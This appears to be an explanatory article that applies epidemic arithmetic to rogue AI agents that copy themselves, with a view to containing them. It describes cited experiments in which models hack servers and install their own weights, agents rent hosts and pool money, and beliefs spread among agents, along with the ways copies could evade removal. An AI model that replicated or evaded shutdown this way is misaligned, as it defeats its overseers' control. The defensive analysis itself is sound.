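# Epidemic control as a model for responding to self-copying rogue AI

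## What does it mean to treat self-copying AI as an epidemic?

Epidemic control is the set of methods public health authorities use to slow, stop or wipe out an infectious disease. They look for cases, isolate them, vaccinate the people around them and watch for the disease's return. The methods rest on simple arithmetic. An outbreak grows when each case leads to more than one new case on average, and it dies out when each leads to fewer than one. None of this depends on biology, and computer scientists have long applied it to worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. Researchers now apply it to AI models, some of which can set up working copies of themselves on other machines.

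A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. If it runs on a single computer, somebody can find that computer and switch it off, but once it has copied itself, this stops only one copy. The evaluation group METR described such self-copying agents in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) later showed experimentally that a model can break into a vulnerable server and install itself there, and that the new copy can do the same to the next server. The paper concluded that defenders would have to disable every copy. Health authorities are used to similar situations; when a disease is already in many places, they try to slow its spread, and only sometimes try to eliminate every case.

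### What a copy consists of

Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by training. Running it takes hardware with enough fast memory to hold the weights, usually the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. Air and colleagues used two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and one such GPU for smaller models in the same family.

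A running model only produces text. It acts through a harness, an ordinary program that passes the model's text to the computer as commands, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats. A set of written instructions, called the prompt, guides the model throughout. The model, harness and prompt together make an agent.

To copy itself, an agent has to break into or rent another computer, put its weights, harness and prompt there, start the software that runs the model, and check that the new model answers. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success only when the replica responded to requests. That rule makes sense in general, because a weights file that is only stored on a disk can't spread further by itself. In the epidemic model, a copy is one running instance, and its host is the computer, device or rented account on which it runs.

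### Three kinds of replicator

Several rather different things go by the name of self-replicating AI, and what separates them is how much has to travel.

In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied itself in the most literal way, by transferring the weights directly from the old machine to the new one, and the copy needed nothing further from outside. In a smaller share, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that it could download the same model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Downloading means the agent doesn't have to transfer the weights from its own machine, but it gives the website's operators a chance to notice or refuse. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so in the experiments they installed Qwen's instead. Unlike a disease, a Claude agent therefore produced offspring of a different kind, a Qwen agent.

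In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that installs an open-weight model on machines with a GPU. On weaker devices it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to a GPU machine that the worm has already taken over.

A personality self-replicator is an AI agent that spreads by copying a small set of text files rather than a model's weights. The term comes from *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, prompted by OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew a wave of interest from late January 2026. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files, some 50 kilobytes in all, that set out each agent's character and instructions. An agent only has to transfer these files to copy itself, because the framework is free to download and the language model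 it relies on usually runs on a company's servers. In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, it uses her credentials to rent a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files across and starts a second instance. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte. The text files, even with a generous allowance for accumulated notes, are a millionth of that size and upload in about a second.

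On this argument, current agents can copy themselves because each technical step is routine. Getting money is harder, but free hosting exists, some owners leave a card number or an open payment account within the agent's reach, and a few agents have begun to earn something. Shutting the copies down could be simple or very difficult. A hosting company can close the server if it notices the agent, which looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The model's provider can refuse service, but the agent can switch to another provider. Card companies can cut off funds, but cryptocurrency is harder to stop. Defenders can look for security flaws in the agent's framework, though its developers also patch them. Meanwhile, the files change from copy to copy, and the versions that persist and spread become more common, so a population that defenders could have removed early may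 be much harder to remove later. Even so, eggsyntax rated the danger well below that of a model escaping with its weights, and closer to that of computer viruses, which have caused considerable financial losses and damaged trust without threatening civilisation.

These agents are easiest to control while they depend on a model that a company can refuse to provide. When the post appeared in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, and few companies sold them. That dependence has been weakening. By June, Guan and colleagues had a worm running on an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, so no company could refuse it service, though it ran inside a harness they had built for the purpose. Such an agent might start out as 50 kilobytes of text and begin carrying model weights as soon as it finds the hardware.

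In the remaining case, the only thing copied is a piece of text, which passes between agents that are already running and changes what they do, including what they pass on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief to spread, anything from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Some of the other agents, whose job was to write software, recorded the belief in their memory files as their own. Here the host is the agent itself, the weights stay where they were, and wiping the agent's memory may be enough for recovery.

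### Susceptible, infected, removed

The standard model of an epidemic divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and removed people can no longer do either because they have recovered with immunity or died. People move only from susceptible to infected to removed. The rate of new infections depends on how many people are infected and how many are still susceptible, while the rate at which people leave the infected group depends on how long an infection lasts. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, and cases multiply. Later, infected people mostly meet others who have already had the disease, so new cases fall below recoveries and the outbreak ends, usually before everyone has caught it.

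For self-copying AI, the susceptible are machines that could run a copy, and the infected are machines that are running one. Removal is anything that ends a copy: shutdown, wiping, a patch with a clean restart, or an account running out of money. People who have had measles are normally immune for life, but a computer that has been wiped and not patched immediately becomes susceptible again and can acquire a new copy within the hour. The outbreak therefore won't necessarily end on its own, and it may settle at a level where new copies replace the ones that defenders remove.

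*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the epidemic model to unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents. An agent recovers when it recognises the unsafe behaviour and stops, and outsiders can interrupt the spread by isolating the agent. The model explicitly does not require lasting immunity, so the next message may lead a recovered agent back into the unsafe behaviour.

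The rest of the vocabulary carries over with varying success.

| Disease term | Computing counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A computer, device or rented account on which a copy can run; for contagious instructions, a running agent | Hosts differ more than people do: in Guan and colleagues' worm, only machines with a GPU could run the model |
| Infection | A copy starts running on the host | Weights can sit on a disk for years without running |
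| Recovery | Someone ends the copy and puts the host back into use | Recovery by itself leaves no immunity |
| Immunity by patching | A repair to the flaw through which the copy got in | The repair covers that flaw only |
| Vaccine | A patch that arrives before any copy does, or a warning in an agent's instructions | Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning gave near-total immunity, but only against ideas, which is no help against a break-in |
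| Quarantine | Cutting a machine off from its network, or suspending an account | A machine in quarantine also stops doing its ordinary work |
| Culling | Shutting down or erasing hosts, healthy ones included, to leave copies nowhere to run | Owners can restore a machine from a backup |
| Reservoir | Stored files, private machines or hidden networks from which copies can start again | A stored file needs no living host and does not decay like a germ |

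Reservoirs are already easy to find. At the time of eggsyntax's post, the public held about 51,000 copies of the OpenClaw code, any of which could be used to start an agent. The post also gives the example of Emotet, malware that was spreading again within a year of a 2021 operation in which police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests.

### What is exact and what is only suggestive

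Epidemiology's way of counting offspring applies exactly to self-copying AI. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an experimental study of contagion among agents, defines it the same way, with agents in place of patients. The generation interval, the time between an infection and the infections it causes, also carries over in this way.

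The count requires a rule for what makes one member of the population, and once that rule is fixed, the arithmetic applies literally. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a member as an active AI system that can help add more such systems. Copying a file, acquiring a computer or restarting a program does not enlarge the population unless it results in another such system, and a controller with several subagents counts once if they act as one system. Existing agents that join in also count, so the population can grow through recruitment as well as copying. A different rule would give a different R. For Guan and colleagues' worm, for instance, an analyst could count agent programs or only the GPU machines that run their models.

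Immunity is a much looser comparison, because a computer does not learn from an infection as a body does. Patching comes closest, and it works well against ordinary worms. A worm such as WannaCry, which struck in 2017, carries a fixed set of break-in methods and stops where someone has closed those holes. Guan and colleagues' worm devises an attack for each machine it targets, so a patched machine remains susceptible through any other weakness it has. If a copy rents its host, there is no flaw to patch.

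The comparison with symptoms is weaker still. Papadopoulos and colleagues liken the behaviour a mind virus causes, apart from spreading, to the symptoms of an illness. In medicine, doctors can use a symptom such as a rash to decide whom to isolate, and people who feel ill tend to stay at home. A rogue copy may show no outward sign, in which case defenders will have to build their own way to detect it. "Mutation" also needs care, because Wu and colleagues use it for an agent going astray while its weights stay the same, whereas eggsyntax uses it for changes in the files that define the agent.

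### How far a response can get

Epidemiologists distinguish between control, elimination and eradication more strictly than ordinary speech does. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives definitions from a 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and continuing the effort that keeps it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination of an infection means no new infections within a defined area, again with continued effort, as with polio in many countries. Eradication means a permanent end to new infections worldwide, after which the measures can stop, as with smallpox. An infection is endemic when it persists in a population without being reintroduced from outside.

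Measles shows how a country can slip from elimination back to endemic spread. According to *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026), the United States held elimination status from 2000 until 2026. The status meant, among other things, that no uncontrolled spread within the country had lasted 12 months, though there could still be cases. In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, after its experts found that the same lineage of the virus had circulated without a break for at least 12 months in each country, according to *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (Xinhua, 2026). Canada had lost the status a year earlier (PAHO, 2025). *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the virus came back largely among unvaccinated people, which is the kind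 of return that "continued effort" guards against.

The lineage test would be hard to apply to AI. Virologists can tell a continuing chain of infection from a new importation because the virus's genes change slightly as it spreads. Copies of a weights file are identical, so investigators would need logs or other traces to tell whether a new copy came from one they missed or from outside.

The terms are somewhat disputed. In a proposal on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, one group suggested replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication". The Carter Center, an American charity, adds a category for diseases that are no longer "a public health problem", with a threshold it calls arbitrary, which for leprosy is fewer than one case per 10,000 people.

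The choice of aim determines how a response is organised and funded. According to Dowdle, an eradication programme costs more in the short term than control, carries a greater risk of failure and draws money and attention away from other problems. It also suffers if some countries do not follow the strategy. In return it has a clear endpoint, after which control programmes can cease. Control has no endpoint, but partial success still helps, since halving the cases roughly halves the harm. If an eradication campaign stalls after removing 99 per cent of a disease, it has achieved only control, at the higher cost of eradication.

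For rogue AI, eradication would mean reaching every running copy in every country and then preventing new ones from being started from stored files. Open weights sit on private disks all over the world, unlike the remaining smallpox virus, which is kept under guard in laboratories. Control would mean tolerating some copies, as the world does with computer viruses, and funding detection and cleanup indefinitely.

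Whether defenders can tolerate any copies depends on what a copy can do. A few agents running scams on rented servers may be tolerable. In eggsyntax's view, a model advanced enough to escape with its own weights would also be advanced enough to make an AI takeover a real risk, in which case even a handful of copies might be too many. But two months after eggsyntax's post, Air and colleagues got a model small enough for a single GPU to copy its own weights to a vulnerable server. Agents that carry their own weights could therefore be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on the model, and defenders would have to know which model they were facing before deciding how many copies to tolerate.

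## What decides whether a population of copies grows or dies out?

However many copies defenders can tolerate, they need to know whether the number is rising or falling. That depends on whether the reproduction number, R, is above or below one. For a disease, epidemiologists get R by multiplying the number of contacts an infected person has each day, the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and the number of days the person stays infectious, as in *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*. For software, a contact becomes an attempt to start a copy on another machine:

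R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt yields a running copy × days that a copy survives

### Attempts, success and survival

Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue agent makes five attempts a day to copy itself, 4 per cent of them produce a running copy, and a copy survives for ten days on average. Each copy then makes fifty attempts on average, of which two succeed, so R is 2.

Five attempts a day, each with a 4 per cent chance of success, make 0.2 births per copy per day. If a copy's daily risk of removal stays the same however long it has been running, an average life of ten days means 0.1 deaths per copy per day. The population therefore gains 0.1 copies a day for every copy it already has, so it grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.1). R is the birth rate divided by the death rate, which here is 2. Allen's *An Introduction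 to Stochastic Epidemic Models* likewise writes R as the rate of infection divided by the rate at which people leave the infected group. Wu and colleagues do the same for unsafe behaviour among agents. They multiply the rate at which a rogue agent passes its state to others by the chance that a recipient adopts it, then divide by the rate at which agents recover or are isolated.

If defenders find copies sooner and cut average survival to four days, each copy has time for only twenty attempts, and R falls to 0.8. Births stay at 0.2 per copy per day but deaths rise to 0.25, so the population halves about every two weeks. The population would hold steady if copies survived five days on average.

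A shrinking population still produces new copies. At an R of 0.8, one copy leads on average to 0.8 further copies, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of five copies including the original. At an R of 0.95, the total is twenty. Each of these lineages eventually dies out, but Cadotte (2026) points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* that the total number of copies can still grow if new lineages keep arriving from outside.

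Crawley and Tanaka express the same threshold as a success rate. The losses they count include copies that defenders detect or shut down, lose access to their machines, or use up their budgets. When copies work separately, the population grows only if the success rate is higher than the fraction of copies lost during one attempt divided by the number of copies each success adds. The threshold shifts if copies help one another. In the example, an attempt takes a fifth of a day, 2 per cent of copies are lost in that time, and a success adds one copy, so the agent needs a success rate above 2 per cent. If one stolen password opened ten machines, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent. An evaluator who measures only how often a model copies itself successfully therefore can't tell whether a population of such copies would grow.

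Each kind of defence lowers a different factor of R. Patching lowers the chance that an attempt works, detection and removal shorten survival, and limits on traffic or new accounts reduce the number of attempts. Halving any one of these halves R, but how fast the population responds depends on which one changes. Patching that cuts the success rate from 4 to 1.6 per cent brings R to 0.8, as does cutting survival from ten days to four. But with patching, existing copies still run for their usual ten days, so the population takes about 35 days to halve, compared with 14 when survival is cut.

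Detection and removal should also be considered separately, because a copy survives until somebody notices it and then shuts it down. Suppose a copy survives for ten days, of which noticing it takes eight and shutting it down takes two. Instant shutdown would reduce R only from 2 to 1.6. Noticing copies within two days would reduce it to 0.8, even if shutdown still took two days.

### Copies that pay rent

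For a copy that rents its host, the limit is money, and R takes another form:

R = earnings over a copy's life, after running costs ÷ cost of starting another copy

Suppose the copy in the example earns €8 a day and spends €3 a day on its server and its model. It saves €50 in ten days, and if a new copy costs €25 to start, R is again 2. If it survives only four days, it saves €20 and R is 0.8. Defenders could also bring R down from 2 to 1 with a deposit or identity check that doubled the cost of starting a copy. A fall in earnings from €8 to €5.50 a day, a cut of less than a third, would have the same effect, because the running costs stay the same and the whole loss comes out of savings.

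*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for an agent to support itself and reproduce. The agent's expected revenue has to cover what it spends on the model, tools, cloud computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It can reproduce once its savings exceed the price of a new copy. The lineage persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down, which means R is above one.

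Dividing savings by cost overestimates R if copies lose their unspent savings when defenders remove them. In the example, a copy that saves €5 a day can't start its first offspring until day five, so if someone wipes the machine on day four, the €20 it has saved may be lost. If removed copies always lose their unspent savings, R is about 1.5 instead of 2, and about 0.4 instead of 0.8. Copies can avoid this loss by pooling their money. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share one, or each pays part of its surplus into a common fund. A shared wallet loses less money, but whoever controls it can cut off the whole population's funds at once.

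*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a self-copying program that rents its own servers. The program follows fixed rules and contains no AI model. Each copy shares freely licensed videos and pays for its server in Bitcoin, at €98 for 30 days. Every twelve hours it decides whether to extend its lease or start a child. With the default settings, a copy starts a child only if it can still afford 90 days of its own rent afterwards, and a copy with less than two days left sends its remaining money to the richest copy it can detect. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program against a simulated server market and a private Bitcoin network. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the population reached 33 copies within 25 days, produced no more children, and was extinct by day 153. At that price €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time,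 and copying only spread those days over more machines, so the rapid growth in the first three weeks was not a sign that the population could sustain itself.

In a second run the program had an income, and over 510 days there were 268 births and 190 deaths. The researchers set the income generously, at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed in the simulation. They suspended the income whenever the population reached 60, because their computer could not handle many more copies. The run is good evidence that the copying and payment mechanisms work, but not that such a population could earn enough to pay its own rent.

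Evidence on what AI agents can earn is still thin. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. By November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the ability to do the work is much less of an obstacle than it was. The index measures finished work, but a rogue copy would also need to find clients, get paid and spend less than it earned. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that made about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model non-stop for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for all other expenses, including setting up another copy.

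### Why a single copy often dies out

R is an average, so even when it is 2, one copy may start five others and another none. Luck matters a great deal while there are only a few copies. Mathematicians describe this stage with a branching process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring, each of those does the same, and no line of descent affects any other. Jacob (2010), in *Branching Processes*, notes its use as an approximation for the beginning of an epidemic. The approximation works then because almost every host is still available and copies don't compete for them.

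The chance of extinction takes only a few steps to work out. Call it q for a population that starts from one copy. The next thing to happen to that copy is either a birth or its removal. With 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths a day, removal comes first one time in three, and the line ends there. Two times in three a birth comes first. There are then two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability q × q. So:

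q = 1/3 + 2/3 × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/2. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* gives a theorem that a branching process has some chance of surviving forever whenever R0 is above one. The probability of extinction must therefore be less than 1, which leaves 1/2. So the line descended from a single copy with an R of 2 dies out half the time without any special effort by defenders. For other constant rates with R above one, the same steps give an extinction probability of 1/R.

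If ten independent copies each have a 1/2 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, give the general formula for the chance of a major epidemic: 1 − (1/R0)^n, where n is the number of initial cases. They also simulated outbreaks with an R0 of 2, each starting with one case in a population of 1,000. Almost every outbreak infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860.

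Lines that die out by chance tend to do so early. In the example, about 39 of every 100 lines that start from a single copy die out within ten days, and only about 11 more die out after that.

This makes early removal far more valuable than late removal. Removing the only copy raises the chance of extinction from 1/2 to certainty. Removing one copy out of ten raises it from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, or about a tenth of a percentage point, so the first removal increases the chance of extinction by 512 times as much. Defenders also have less time than the average growth rate suggests. The average population reaches ten after 23 days, but that average includes lines that have died out. Among surviving lines, the average reaches ten after about 17 days, and defenders will be chasing only those.

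The power of ten holds only if the copies are independent. Ten copies on a single rented account may all stop when the hosting company suspends it, so for this purpose they are closer to one copy than to ten. To judge how firmly a population is established, defenders should count the separate accounts, networks and sources of money as well as the copies.

### Running out of open hosts

As a population grows, each copy eventually produces fewer new ones, because more attempts reach machines that already run a copy or that defenders have closed. Suppose R0 in the example is 2 before anyone has organised a response. When half the hosts are no longer open, half of the attempts that would have worked fail, so the success rate drops from 4 to 2 per cent and R drops to 1. In general, R, which Allen calls the replacement number, equals R0 times the share of hosts still open.

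This has little effect on growth early on. If there are a million suitable hosts and a thousand of them run copies, R has fallen only from 2 to 1.998. The example population takes about 69 days on average to grow from one copy to a thousand.

Defenders can get the same effect in advance by closing hosts before any copy reaches them. For spread to stop, R0 times the open share must be no more than one, so the open share must be no more than 1/R0. The share that needs protection is therefore:

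1 − 1/R0

To stop the population of copies from growing, half of all hosts must be protected if R0 is 2, two thirds if it is 3, and 90 per cent if it is 10. This threshold is a standard guide for vaccination programmes, and *Stochastic monotonicity and continuity properties of functions defined on Crump-Mode-Jagers branching processes* (2014) traces it back at least to 1964. Its appeal is that unprotected hosts benefit too. A copy that lands on one of them may still start another, but on average it starts no more than one.

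Many more hosts are infected if the copies are left to use them up than if half are protected beforehand. When half the hosts have been used up, many copies are still running, and each starts almost one more before it ends. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives an equation for the final size of an unchecked epidemic. With an R0 of 2, about 80 per cent of the population catches the disease, which agrees with the larger outbreaks in Thompson and colleagues' simulation. Applied to machines, this figure assumes that a host can't be infected again after it loses its copy, but it can be if its owner wipes it without patching it.

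In the same simple model, only about 15 per cent of hosts run copies at the same time, even at the peak. The difference between this peak and the total ever infected matters to a response team that can clear only a limited number of machines a day. Thompson and colleagues give the example of Eyam, an English village where, according to most reports, plague killed 250 to 260 of about 350 people in 1665 and 1666, though models suggest that only around 30 were infected at any one time.

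The formula 1 − 1/R0 rests on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for AI copies. One is that a patch protects a host completely. If R0 is 2 and a patch stops only 80 per cent of otherwise successful attempts, defenders have to patch 62.5 per cent of hosts. If it stops fewer than half, patching every host is not enough. Patches that weak are a serious possibility against Guan and colleagues' worm, which looks for another weakness when one is closed.

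The formula also assumes that defenders choose hosts at random, but they can do better. Vegvari and colleagues cite a model of a mild form of smallpox in Brazil in which the best choice of whom to vaccinate required a third fewer vaccinations than vaccinating households at random. The formula assumes that copies try hosts at random too, but a copy that rents its hosts can choose among hosting companies. If half of them refuse its business, it can go to the other half, and R may hardly change.

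### How many and how fast

R has no units of time. An R of 2 means that each generation is twice the size of the last, but a generation could take ten days or ten minutes. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) show in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that, with constant rates, the daily growth rate is R minus 1, divided by the average generation time. In the example, R is 2 and the generation time is ten days, so the growth rate is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1 a day, the same as before.

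Two replicators can therefore have the same R but very different doubling times, or the same doubling time but different values of R. The table compares the worked example with one replicator that has the same R and one that has the same doubling time.

| | Worked example | Fast, short-lived copies | Slow, long-lived copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 4% | 2.5% |
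| Average survival | 10 days | 1 day | 40 days |
| R | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Doubling time | 7 days | 17 hours | 7 days |
| Chance that one copy's line dies out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Share of hosts to protect | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Survival at which R would be 1 | 5 days | 12 hours | 8 days |

If defenders have prepared in advance, the fast replicator is no harder to stop than the worked example, because protecting half the hosts is enough in both cases. If they have to react, the fast replicator is much harder to stop. After ten days, one copy has grown on average to fewer than three in the worked example, and to about 22,000 with the fast replicator, if there are that many hosts.

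The long-lived copies double in number every seven days, just as in the worked example, so defenders can't tell the two cases apart from the count alone. They might conclude that protecting half the hosts would be enough, though it would leave R at 2.5. This replicator's R is high because nobody removes it for 40 days, and cutting survival to four days would lower R to 0.5, below the 0.8 of the worked example. *Why the Spectral Radius?* similarly notes that an infection that spreads poorly can still have a high R0 if people carry it for a long time, and a highly infectious one can have a low R0 if they recover quickly. To tell which measure will work best, defenders therefore need to know whether a high R comes from frequent births or from long survival.

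In a real outbreak, investigators would probably see the doubling time first and have to work back to R. To do that, they need to know how generation times vary as well as their average. If every copy waited exactly ten days and then started two others at once, R would still be 2, but the population would double every ten days instead of every seven. Constant rates give faster growth because some offspring start early and soon have offspring of their own. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, uses the relation R0 = e^(rT) for generations of fixed length T and a growth rate r. Investigators who saw copies double every seven days, and knew that generations averaged ten days, would get an R of 2 by assuming constant rates and 2.7 by assuming fixed intervals. They would need to protect 50 per cent of hosts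 on the first estimate and 63 per cent on the second.

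## When does the reproduction number mislead?

The rule that a population dies out when R is below one assumes that new copies come only from existing ones, that copies and hosts are much alike, that copies don't help one another, and that defences stay the same from one generation to the next. If any of these assumptions is false, a population can persist or even grow although R appears to be below one. R can also overstate the risk, because a copy with an R well above one may nearly always fail to start an outbreak.

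### Copies that keep arriving

Suppose each rogue copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, but ten new copies also appear in every generation, because people start them from stored weights or because authorised agents escape. Once there are 50 copies, they leave 40 successors, the ten arrivals make up the difference, and the number stays at 50. In general, if m copies arrive per generation, the population settles at:

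m / (1 − R)

Halving the arrivals to five or cutting R to 0.6 would reduce the population to 25. If R rose to 0.95, the same ten arrivals would sustain 200 copies. Removing all 50 copies at once would help only briefly, because there would be ten in the next generation, 18 in the one after, and about 30 by the fourth. Cadotte cites Anthropic's stated objective of keeping unauthorised replication "subcritical", which means an R below one. With a steady inflow, meeting that objective would contain the population but not eliminate it.

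In the first of Cadotte's four counterexamples to the simple rule, the population that copies escape from is growing. A developer starts with 1,000 authorised agents, and their number rises by 10 per cent per generation. In each generation, one unauthorised copy escapes for every hundred authorised agents. Each escaped copy again leaves 0.8 successors, so every escaped lineage eventually dies out. After 24 generations there are still about 330 unauthorised copies, and their number is also rising by 10 per cent per generation. Removing copies faster would make the rogue population smaller, but it would still grow at the same rate, even if escaped copies left no successors. To stop the growth, the developer would have to reduce the escape rate per agent at least as fast as it adds agents.

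Investigators who looked only at the number of copies would estimate R at 1 in the first example and 1.1 in the second. They would get the true figure of 0.8 only if they excluded the copies that came from outside.

### Copies that differ

R is an average over all copies, and the mix of copies can change. Suppose 99 copies leave 0.8 successors each on average, while one belongs to a faster type that leaves 1.2, and successors inherit their parent's type. The average R is 0.804. The expected population falls from 100 to about 16 in twelve generations, which looks like success. But by then more than half the copies are the faster type, and by generation 26 the expected population is above 100 again.

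Cadotte's counterexample applies the same process to authorised agents. Nine agents each produce an unauthorised copy at 1 per cent of their opportunities, and each leaves one authorised successor. A tenth agent does so at 51 per cent of its opportunities and leaves two authorised successors. The average rate starts at 6 per cent, under an evaluator's limit of 11 per cent, and reaches 16 per cent two generations later, though no agent has changed its behaviour. With a total of ten opportunities per generation, about 22 unauthorised copies appear over eight generations, compared with 4.8 if both types had left equally many successors.

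A defence can cause this shift if it halves the reproduction of the low-risk type but doesn't affect the other. The expected number of unauthorised copies then falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.3, if opportunities shrink along with the population, but rises to 22 if there are still ten opportunities per generation.

Copies can also differ in ways they don't pass on. For example, one copy may land on a machine with many saved passwords and another on a machine with none. Epidemiologists measure such unevenness with the dispersion parameter, k, an approach Lloyd-Smith and colleagues pioneered in 2005. Each case has its own expected number of offspring, drawn from a distribution with mean R, and the actual number varies around that by chance. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* gives the variance as R + R²/k, so a smaller k means more uneven spread.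 The constant rates in the previous section's worked example correspond to a k of 1.

The table shows the effect of k when R is 2. The last column compares the average size of the lines that survive after many generations with the average over all lines.

| k | Copies with no offspring | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that ten copies' lines all die out | Size of surviving lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
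| Very large (all copies alike) | 14% | 20% | About 1 in 8 million | 1.3 times the average |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 31% | 9 times |

With a k of 0.1, most outbreaks die out and a few grow rapidly. COVID-19 appears to have spread this way. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put its k at about 0.1, which suggests that about 10 per cent of cases caused 80 per cent of transmission. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites values of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS, two related diseases.

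An evaluator who releases a few copies in a test network and sees them all die out has therefore learned less than it seems. With a k of 0.1, it would be unsurprising for ten in a row to die out even at an R of 2. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that a large outbreak is also possible when R is below one. At an R of 0.8, a line started by one copy averages five copies in total, whatever the value of k. If k is 0.1, four lines in five end with the first copy, and the rest average 21 copies. If k is 1, the lines that get past the first copy average ten.

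When spread is uneven, defenders can target the copies that spread most. If 100 copies leave 200 successors and ten of the copies account for 160 of them, stopping those ten before they spread cuts R from 2 to 0.4. Stopping ten at random cuts it only to 1.8 on average. It is hard to know in advance which ten they will be, though machines with many stored credentials or large budgets would be sensible places to look. Successful targeting may also leave defenders facing copies that spread more evenly, since those would lose less to it.

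Estimates of the dispersion parameter k depend heavily on whether investigators count the cases that infected nobody. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that leaving those cases out raised its estimates about tenfold. Investigators could easily make the same mistake with AI, because a copy that stops before copying itself leaves few traces.

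### Hosts with very many links

Hosts also differ, above all in how many other hosts a copy can reach from them through links such as saved logins or email contacts. Suppose that of a million hosts, 99 per cent have ten links and 1 per cent have a thousand, and that a copy has a 1 per cent chance of spreading along each link during its life. The average host has about 20 links, so R appears to be 0.2.

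But copies tend to land on hosts with more links than average. They reach a host with a hundred times as many links a hundred times as often, and then have a hundred times as many links to spread along. Because the number of links affects both steps, R depends on the average of its square. The standard approximation multiplies the chance of spreading along a link by the ratio of the average squared number of links to the average number. Here that ratio is about 507, so R is about 5.

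*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined the extreme case of this. In a scale-free network, such as the internet, most members have few links but some have enormously many. As the network grows, its largest hubs grow too, and the average squared number of links per member rises without bound. The minimum chance of transmission per link that lets an infection persist therefore falls towards zero. The paper confirmed this in simulations of networks with up to 8.5 million members, in which a cured member could immediately be infected again.

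The same work found, more reassuringly, that a weakly spreading infection persists only at a very low level. Hosts in its model network have six links on average. An infection with less than a third of the spreading rate it would need in a network with evenly distributed links still survives there, but on only about 0.25 per cent of hosts. The researchers also examined 814 real computer viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000. Strains typically lasted between six and 14 months on a tiny fraction of computers, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought their model explained this persistence. The pattern fits the model, but slow installation of the software may also have kept the viruses alive.

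Every real network is finite and so has some threshold, but it can be very low. A follow-up paper, *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), calculated that the threshold for one typical scale-free network of about 10,000 hosts is close to a tenth of the threshold for an even network with the same average number of links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) therefore warns against ignoring uneven links on the grounds that a network is finite. According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), the threshold also vanishes in a wider range of large networks if cured hosts can be reinfected than if they become immune. A computer that its owner wipes but doesn't patch can be reinfected.

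Targeted protection changes the result far more than finite size does. In the example with a million hosts and an R of 5, defenders using the usual formula, 1 − 1/R0, would have to protect 80 per cent of hosts if they chose them at random. Protecting only the 1 per cent of hosts that have a thousand links would bring R below 0.1, partly because every other host would lose about half of its links. This works only against copies that have to follow links, not against copies that can attack any address on the internet or rent a server from any company.

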